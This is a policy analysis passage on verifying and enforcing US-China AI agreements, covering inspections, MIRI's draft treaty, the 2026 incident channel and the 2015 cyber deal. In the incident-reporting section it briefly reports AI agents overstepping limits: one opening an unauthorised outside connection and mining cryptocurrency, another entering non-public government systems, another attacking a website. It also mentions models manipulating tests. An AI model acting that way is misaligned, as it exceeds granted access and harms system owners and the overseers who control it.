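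The inspections in Iraq show how access can endanger the country being inspected. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons also learned about Iraq's military sites and the security of its leaders, which an enemy could use to plan an attack. AI inspectors could learn where a rival's most valuable data centres are, how well it protects them and how its developers train their models. If most of a company's lead comes from better algorithms, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests, letting inspectors see its code is riskier than letting them count its chips.

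In the game between countries A and B, shared restraint is worth 2 more to A than a race. Suppose full access to A's code would make detection almost certain, but leaks would reduce A's payoff by 3. A would refuse. If sealed sensors reduced A's payoff by only 0.5 and gave B a 60 per cent chance of detecting a breach in time, A would accept. B would then find restraint worthwhile if the chance of A complying were at least 44 per cent, down from 67 per cent without a check. The weaker check therefore allows an agreement that the stronger one would prevent. The figures for leaks and detection are invented, but this trade-off is why engineers put so much effort into limiting what an inspector sees.

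Techniques like zero-knowledge proofs could let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without giving up their secrets, according to Lawfare. Amodo, a hardware firm, likewise favours checking narrow claims while withholding weights and data in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound.

These techniques reduce the conflict but do not remove it. Both sides must trust the device as well as the mathematics. A tap that B built might send out more than it should, while one that A built might record less than it should. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to examine the equipment, and several parties to approve any action if a device can also shut chips down. Secrecy is hardest to reconcile with the search for hidden sites, because B cannot confirm that a building contains no AI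 chips without learning something about what it does contain, and A may have a legitimate military reason to object.

### Can foreign inspectors replace a regulator?

The case for replacement is that B cares about what A's chips are doing, whoever is responsible. A sensor that B controls can detect a breach equally well whether a company is disobeying A's government or the government itself is being dishonest. B no longer has to judge how competent A's regulator is or worry that A keeps it weak on purpose. B can also do some monitoring without A's help, such as studying satellite images and, where B or its allies control the factories, tracking new chips. If B finds a breach, it can impose sanctions or resume its own development.

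The argument against relying on direct verification is that somebody still has to make private companies cooperate. A chip register is incomplete unless the law requires owners to report purchases, sales and losses. Inspectors need a legal right to enter a company's property. If monitoring detects a possible violation, somebody must have the power to stop the training run. The reporting law, the right of entry and the power to stop a run usually depend on the company's home state.

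The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, was not enough on its own to open private American chemical plants to international inspectors. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to implement it until October 1998. That law set out how officials could obtain a warrant if a company refused to admit inspectors. It also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

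Enforcement also has to be fast. Suppose a meter detects a forbidden run on 100,000 chips on its first day. If inspectors need ten days to gain entry and a court needs another two weeks to order a halt, the developer has to stop on day 25, four days before it would reach 10^26 operations. If the developer's appeal delays the order by a week, the run will finish first. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a workable pact needs enforceable "brakes" as well as shared warning signs. B can provide many of the warnings, but without A's help its only brakes are sanctions, sabotage and force, which are slow or extremely dangerous.

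Most proposed agreements assume that the home state will cooperate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that seven use on-site inspectors and four require an authority to approve training runs in advance. On-site inspectors need the home state's permission, whereas intelligence agencies can sometimes operate without it.

### A test: MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is a good test because it assumes little trust and relies heavily on verification. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training above about 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

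Under the earlier example's assumptions, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit on chips supports the ban well. But they would pass 10^22 in about 18 days, so at the lower threshold the agreement depends more on small operators applying for approval. They are unlikely to apply unless somebody can punish them for not doing so.

The work divides roughly as follows.

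| Task | What other states can do | What the home state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Gather intelligence | Make owners report them and search for the rest |
| Track new chips | Monitor supply chains and restrict exports | Control sales within the country |
| Check how chips are used | Supply inspectors and sensors | Give inspectors lasting access to private sites |
| Restrict dangerous research | Gather intelligence and interview researchers | Ban the research and prosecute offenders |
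| Stop a violation | Impose sanctions or disrupt the project | Order the developer to stop and enforce the order |

Scher and colleagues include domestic law enforcement in the search for chips. They also rely on legal prohibitions to stop research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes interviews and intelligence gathering more practical. But power meters cannot detect a researcher's new ideas, and a foreign government cannot prosecute researchers who stay in their own country.

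Cheaper training therefore strengthens the case for domestic enforcement. If dangerous models always needed 100,000 chips, foreign sensors at a few dozen sites might be almost enough. As training needs fewer chips, the agreement has to cover more owners, smaller sites and eventually research itself, which only a state with police, courts and a register can supervise. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI methods would weaken it. They also acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will. More than a year later, no government has adopted the plan, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests the methods have advanced.

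Defenders of outside verification are still right that A's officials do not have to be good at judging AI if foreign experts can do it for them. The officials need to keep a register, give inspectors access to sites, and shut a site down when the evidence requires it. A country with six inspectors might manage that even if it could never evaluate a frontier model, and the United States and China clearly could if they chose to. Outside verification can therefore replace much of a regulator's expertise and remove the need to take its word, but the regulator still needs authority over companies.

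A's response to an alarm would also be good evidence of that authority. If A's regulator reached the site within a day and halted the run, B could raise its estimate of A's enforcement capacity, even though a company had broken the rule. If A blocked the inspectors or let the run continue, B would have reason to lower its estimate without waiting for a finished model.

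## The US-China incident channel and cooperation without trust

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to inspections, sensors or limits on training. The channel requires far less trust than a limit on training, but each government still depends on its companies to tell it what has gone wrong.

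### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks specifically on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

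Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

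Trump seemed to rule out anything more. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Two days later, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel but described them differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
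| Purpose | Guard against shared risks and misunderstandings | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Either side can promptly warn the other | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Testing models before release | Expected to be on the agenda | Not listed |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's name for the dialogue. If "super intelligence" means only the most advanced systems, an American official might later think that an accident with an ordinary AI agent does not need reporting. The Chinese wording, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is broad enough to cover a deepfake. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details.

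Neither government has explained publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents each side must report, or what each must do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

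These gaps were partly due to a lack of time. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that someone involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been very short, so the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. The article suggests that they define what counts as a major risk and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also suggests deciding what happens if one side fails to report, which would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy.

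Governments have written such rules before. In 1986, after the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It applies when an accident at a listed type of facility releases radioactive material that could affect another state's safety, and it specifies what information to provide. An AI equivalent would be harder to write because an agent's escape has no measurable quantity comparable to a radiation level.

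### Did the November round take place?

There is no public sign that the two governments held a separate round in November. They had not announced a date by the 17th, and a Caixin article on the 24th still listed the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December.

The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and may have counted that discussion as the next step. Before the summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

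According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement between the leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Like the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, it mainly restrains the governments themselves, so neither government needs a strong AI regulator to keep it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

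### What a useful warning requires at home

To warn a rival country about an incident, a government has to find out about the incident, judge how serious it is, and be willing to share the information. Suppose American developers notice 80 per cent of serious incidents in time to warn anyone, report half of those to Washington, and Washington passes on three-quarters of those reports to China. China would then learn of 30 per cent of serious incidents. If Washington passed on every report, the figure would rise only to 40 per cent. If a law instead got developers to report 90 per cent of the incidents they noticed, it would rise to 54 per cent.

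These numbers are invented, but they show why a reporting law could matter more than goodwill. They also show that China could infer little from silence. If it thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a serious American incident in a given three months, hearing nothing should lower its estimate only to about 15 per cent. With the reporting law, the estimate would fall to about 10 per cent.

No federal law required American developers to report any of the incidents of 2026, and California does not have to pass on the reports it receives. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it. Unless OpenAI had privately told the US government, Washington could have warned Beijing only that an unidentified AI agent had attacked an American site. Beijing would have had reason to want even that warning, since Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face.

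Washington would have needed OpenAI's help with the RubyGems incident too, and with another that EconoTimes reports. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is hard to say which of these incidents threatened national security, so even a well-informed official might reasonably have decided not to send an alert.

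Chinese law probably gives Beijing more information about break-ins. Since November 2025, most network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. The operator of a Chinese website that an AI agent had damaged would clearly have something to report. The duty is less clear for a laboratory whose agent misbehaved but did little damage.

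Chinese laboratories have had such incidents. In a paper posted at the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba described an agent called ROME that, during training, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside server and diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency. The company's security staff first mistook the alerts for an ordinary breach. The researchers published the episode, so Beijing could easily have passed it on. Foreign governments cannot tell how many similar episodes Chinese companies have kept private.

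Even a government that knows the details of an incident may hesitate to share them. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a precise warning would tell the rival's hackers about the flaw before anyone had fixed it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. But a warning without technical detail might not help the other side protect itself.

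If Washington failed to send a warning, Beijing would also have to work out whether American officials had hidden the incident or the company had never told them. This is the same problem as telling cheating from involuntary defection. A clear duty on companies to report incidents would make it easier to solve, because Washington could plausibly claim ignorance less often.

### Weak enforcement or bad intent?

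American officials tend to describe China's government as complicit rather than weak. On 8 September the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, or training one model on another's output. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought this probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

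If officials know what a company is doing and have the power to stop it but choose not to, that suggests a lack of will, even if they didn't order it. In the earlier game, the accusation therefore lowers w, which reflects China's intentions, and barely affects c, which reflects its control over companies. After Shenzhen, Bessent went further and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

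George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. China's foreign ministry has been more diplomatic. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes its spokesman on building relations through "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". He also said the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance.

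The closest thing to a complaint about weak American enforcement comes from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who told 玉渊谭天 that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level, but that California could go first and build mutual trust. His point is fair, although the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. California could exchange technical advice with China but could not promise to restrain American developers.

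Trump's own remarks give China a better reason to doubt American will than CAISI's budget does. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he opposed strong regulations meant to control superintelligence and would not allow them.

Public accusations are imperfect evidence of what officials believe, since accusing a rival of bad faith is politically useful, while calling it incompetent gives it an excuse. Still, if doubts about enforcement mattered to either government, one might expect its officials to mention them sometimes.

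### Three views on whether an agreement is worth having

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank best known for its work on nuclear deterrence, takes the hardest line, arguing that no AI agreement with China is worth having because China will not comply.

Some evidence from outside AI supports this. In September 2015 Xi said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. By 2018 it had reportedly put missiles there. American society is also more open, so journalists, whistleblowers and courts are more likely to expose an American breach than a Chinese one. An agreement that both governments were equally tempted to break could therefore bind the United States more tightly.

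The argument that China will not comply is much stronger against a limit on AI development than against an incident channel. In the earlier game without verification, if China complied only one time in five, restraint would be worth 0.8 to the United States and racing 2.2. But a warning system could still be useful if China sent only one in five of the warnings it should, because the United States would not have given up any AI development to get them. The main risks would be false alarms and mistaking silence for safety. The argument is also too sweeping, since Beijing stopped most of the illegal CFC-11 production after foreigners exposed it.

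Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, argues that a pact between the United States and China can work without trust. Wagman thinks the two countries will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but that neither gains from losing control of its AI. Wagman therefore proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the amount of AI research done by AI alone, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work.

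She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make detection likely enough and penalties heavy enough that each side does better by complying. Likewise, in the game, a detection chance above one in three could deter a government that would otherwise prefer to race alone. But her warning signs are harder to check than a chip count, because most of them appear first inside a company. The penalty is also uncertain. When the Financial Action Task Force lists a country, banks impose much of the penalty, whereas China and the United States would mostly have to punish each other, and the threat to resume a dangerous race may not be credible.

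A third group would start with contact between the two governments. *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before such a crisis occurs (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires only an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. He recommends named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures, which could help each side establish the facts early in a crisis. Chen, by contrast, thinks anything substantive will come only after the two sides have built trust.

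Past hotlines give reason for caution. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart even though a hotline existed. Governments also suspend talks in protest, as China did with several military and climate channels in August 2022 after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue began as part of trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could easily interrupt it.

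Another objection to Lim and Kok, from the Singapore-based researcher Manoj Harjani, is that the proposed system leaves out private companies, so officials could talk every week and still have nothing to report. Regular talks would be more useful if the people running the channel were also in regular contact with developers, and if both governments practised with simulated incidents to find out where information gets held up.

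### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already tried cooperating without trust on a closely related problem. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to help its companies compete. They did not ban ordinary spying. They also promised to respond to each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline.

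The word "knowingly" allowed for weak enforcement. If a Chinese company hired a hacker without the government's knowledge, Beijing would not have broken its commitment. Some Chinese state hackers were also thought to work for private clients in their spare time, so even a sincere central government would have had to bring its own staff under control.

Hacking did fall. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it counted more than 60 active network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

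The agreement cannot explain the whole fall in break-ins, because the fall had begun by the middle of 2014, before the 2015 summit. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial secrets in May 2014, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which tightened central control over hacking. The count includes only break-ins that FireEye could see, and some groups may have become better at hiding.

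There were early signs of cheating. CrowdStrike, another security company, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the leaders announced the agreement, starting the next day. The attempts failed, and the hackers may not yet have received new orders. By November 2018, however, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but he acknowledged that hacking had dropped sharply at first. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security in a campaign that had stolen data from more than 45 technology companies.

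The National Institute for Public Policy therefore seems right about how the agreement ended, but it seems to underrate the agreement's value, since a few years with fewer thefts were worth having if the agreement caused even part of the decline. The evidence fits Wagman's argument better. China reduced its hacking after the United States showed that it could identify individual officers and threatened penalties, and the main decline began before China made any promise. But researchers cannot separate the effect of those threats from that of China's military reforms, which would have mattered even without American pressure.

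The evidence that contact helps is weaker. Ministers held three rounds of the cyber dialogue by the end of 2016 and met again in 2017, after which contacts lapsed as relations worsened. The hacking had already fallen before the first round. The meetings may have helped keep it low, and their end may have made cheating easier, but worsening relations could explain both the end of the meetings and the later cheating.

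The 2015 agreement was also much easier to police than a limit on AI development would be. Victims and the security companies they hired had every reason to look for break-ins, and could do so on their own networks without entering China. Nobody outside a developer would notice a secret training run in the same way. The United States gave up very little, since it said that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so when China cheated, the United States was no worse off than it would have been with no deal. If it had paused its most advanced AI work in return for China's promise, evidence of cheating that took three years to build up would have come far too late.
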